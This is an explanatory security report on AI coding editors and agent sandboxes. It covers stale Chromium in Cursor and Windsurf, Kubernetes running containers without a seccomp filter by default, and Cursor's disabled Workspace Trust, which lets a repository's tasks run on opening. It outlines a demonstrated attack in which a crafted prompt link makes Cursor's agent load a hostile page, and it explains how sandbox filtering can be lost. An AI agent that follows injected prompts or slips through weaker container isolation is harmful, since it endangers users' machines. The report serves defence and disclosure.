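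### Editors built on VS Code

Cursor and Windsurf are AI coding editors forked from Microsoft's VS Code. VS Code uses Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications that includes Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. A Chromium fix therefore has to pass through Electron and VS Code before it reaches either fork.

In 2025, the security company OX Security found both editors on VS Code 1.99.3, four minor versions behind the current 1.103.2. Their copy of Chromium was six major releases old, while VS Code's own was current. The old copy had at least 80 known vulnerabilities, and attackers were already exploiting several of them elsewhere.

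By October the gap had grown. OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* dates the last Chromium update to March 21, 2025, and counts at least 94 vulnerabilities published since. To show that the gap mattered, the researchers wrote an attack for a flaw that Chromium's developers had already fixed:

1. The victim clicks a link that opens Cursor with a prompt from the attacker.
2. The prompt makes Cursor's agent open a web page in the built-in browser.
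3. A script on that page triggers the flaw and crashes the browser.

The attack worked on the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf and on old versions of VS Code, but not on the current VS Code. A filter that scanned the prompt would have found only a web address, because the harmful script was on the page.

OX Security notified both companies on October 12. Cursor replied that it considers "self-DOS", meaning a user crashing their own program, to be out of scope. Windsurf had not replied when OX Security published its report. OX Security's claim that the same flaw could let an attacker run code is plausible, but its demonstration only caused a crash. OX Security also acknowledges that a browser flaw doesn't always affect a desktop application, so the count of 94 is not a count of working attacks.

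These figures are for 2025. According to KomodoSec (2025), another security company, Windsurf's release notes from that October listed a newer browser version, while the notes for Cursor 2.0 listed none. Users of either editor can compare the Chromium version in its "About" window with the one in VS Code.

### Docker's filter and Kubernetes

Docker uses seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts a process's system calls, to make it harder for a process to escape its container through a kernel bug. Docker's default profile blocks calls that ordinary programs rarely need, so a process in the container can't reach bugs in the kernel code behind those calls.

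Kubernetes did not apply such a profile unless users requested one. Its default setting, "Unconfined", meant no filter. In August 2021, its developers wrote that keeping this default helped with upgrades and compatibility but made it more likely that a program "runs without seccomp at all".

Suppose an operator develops an agent's sandbox with Docker and later runs the same container image on Kubernetes. The agent still can't see the host's home folder. But the system-call filter doesn't carry over, because Docker adds it when starting the container and doesn't store it in the image. A kernel exploit that fails under Docker may therefore succeed on Kubernetes, even though a test that tries to read a forbidden file gives the same result on both platforms.

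This matters for agents that leave isolation to the software that runs the container, as Suwansathit and colleagues found OpenClaw did.

The Kubernetes proposal *KEP-2413* (2021) addressed the missing filter by adding a setting that replaces "Unconfined" with the default profile of the software that runs the containers. The feature became stable in version 1.27, but an administrator has to turn it on for each machine. Otherwise, Kubernetes still applies no profile to containers that don't request one.

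The developers were cautious because some programs need a system call that the profile blocks and would stop working after an upgrade. They recommend testing each application first and turning the filter on one machine at a time. A profile can also run in a mode that records forbidden calls without blocking them, which is useful for finding problems. If the operator forgets to change the mode afterwards, those calls will still go through.

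Even with the setting on, two clusters may have different filters. Some container software always uses its built-in profile, while other software lets the administrator substitute another. Kubernetes' developers considered writing a single profile for all clusters, which would have avoided this, but chose the existing ones to avoid maintaining another. To check a copied sandbox, an operator has to inspect the running container to see which profile it has.

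### Cursor and Workspace Trust

VS Code can run a task automatically when someone opens a folder, for example to start a build. Such tasks are defined in a file inside the folder, so anyone who publishes a project can write them. To protect users, a feature called Workspace Trust keeps the folder in a restricted mode and blocks automatic tasks until the user confirms that they trust it.

Cursor's developers kept VS Code's Workspace Trust code but turned the feature off by default. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) describes a test project containing a task set to run on opening. When a user opened the folder in Cursor, the task ran at once with the user's full rights and without any prompt. The safety property "opening a project runs none of its code" holds in VS Code with Workspace Trust on, but fails in Cursor's default configuration.

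Cursor's other protections don't help here. By default, its agent needs the user's approval to run terminal commands or change configuration files. But the editor, not the agent, starts the task before the user has typed anything, so the command never goes through the approval step.

The survey by Zhu and colleagues supports this comparison. All five raters found that project trust was on by default in GitHub Copilot and opt-in in Cursor. The Copilot source code they used came from Microsoft's VS Code repository.

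Cursor has known about the problem for years. Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* describes a related attack, in which a project's settings name a program that Cursor runs as soon as the user views a PHP file. Imperva found that someone had raised the same issue on GitHub in November 2023 and been told that users could turn on Workspace Trust. Cursor gave Oasis Security much the same answer in 2025 and promised new guidance.

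As of September 2026 the default had not changed. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that restricted mode "breaks AI features" and recommends a basic text editor for untrusted projects. This is a real conflict, because people install Cursor for its AI features and would lose them in every project they hadn't yet approved. The advice works only if users recognise an untrusted project before they open it.

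Oasis Security recommends that users also consider a narrower fix, a setting that stops automatic tasks. This would block the attack that Oasis demonstrated and should leave the AI features working, but it wouldn't cover the PHP setting that Imperva found. Companies can also turn on Workspace Trust for all employees through device-management software.

Zed, an editor with its own codebase, later added a similar protection. According to Zed, a new project stays in restricted mode until the user trusts it, and the editor saves that decision separately for each computer the user connects to. All five raters in the survey found this protection on by default. A user who opens an unfamiliar project is therefore better protected in Zed than in Cursor, whose developers switched off the check they inherited.
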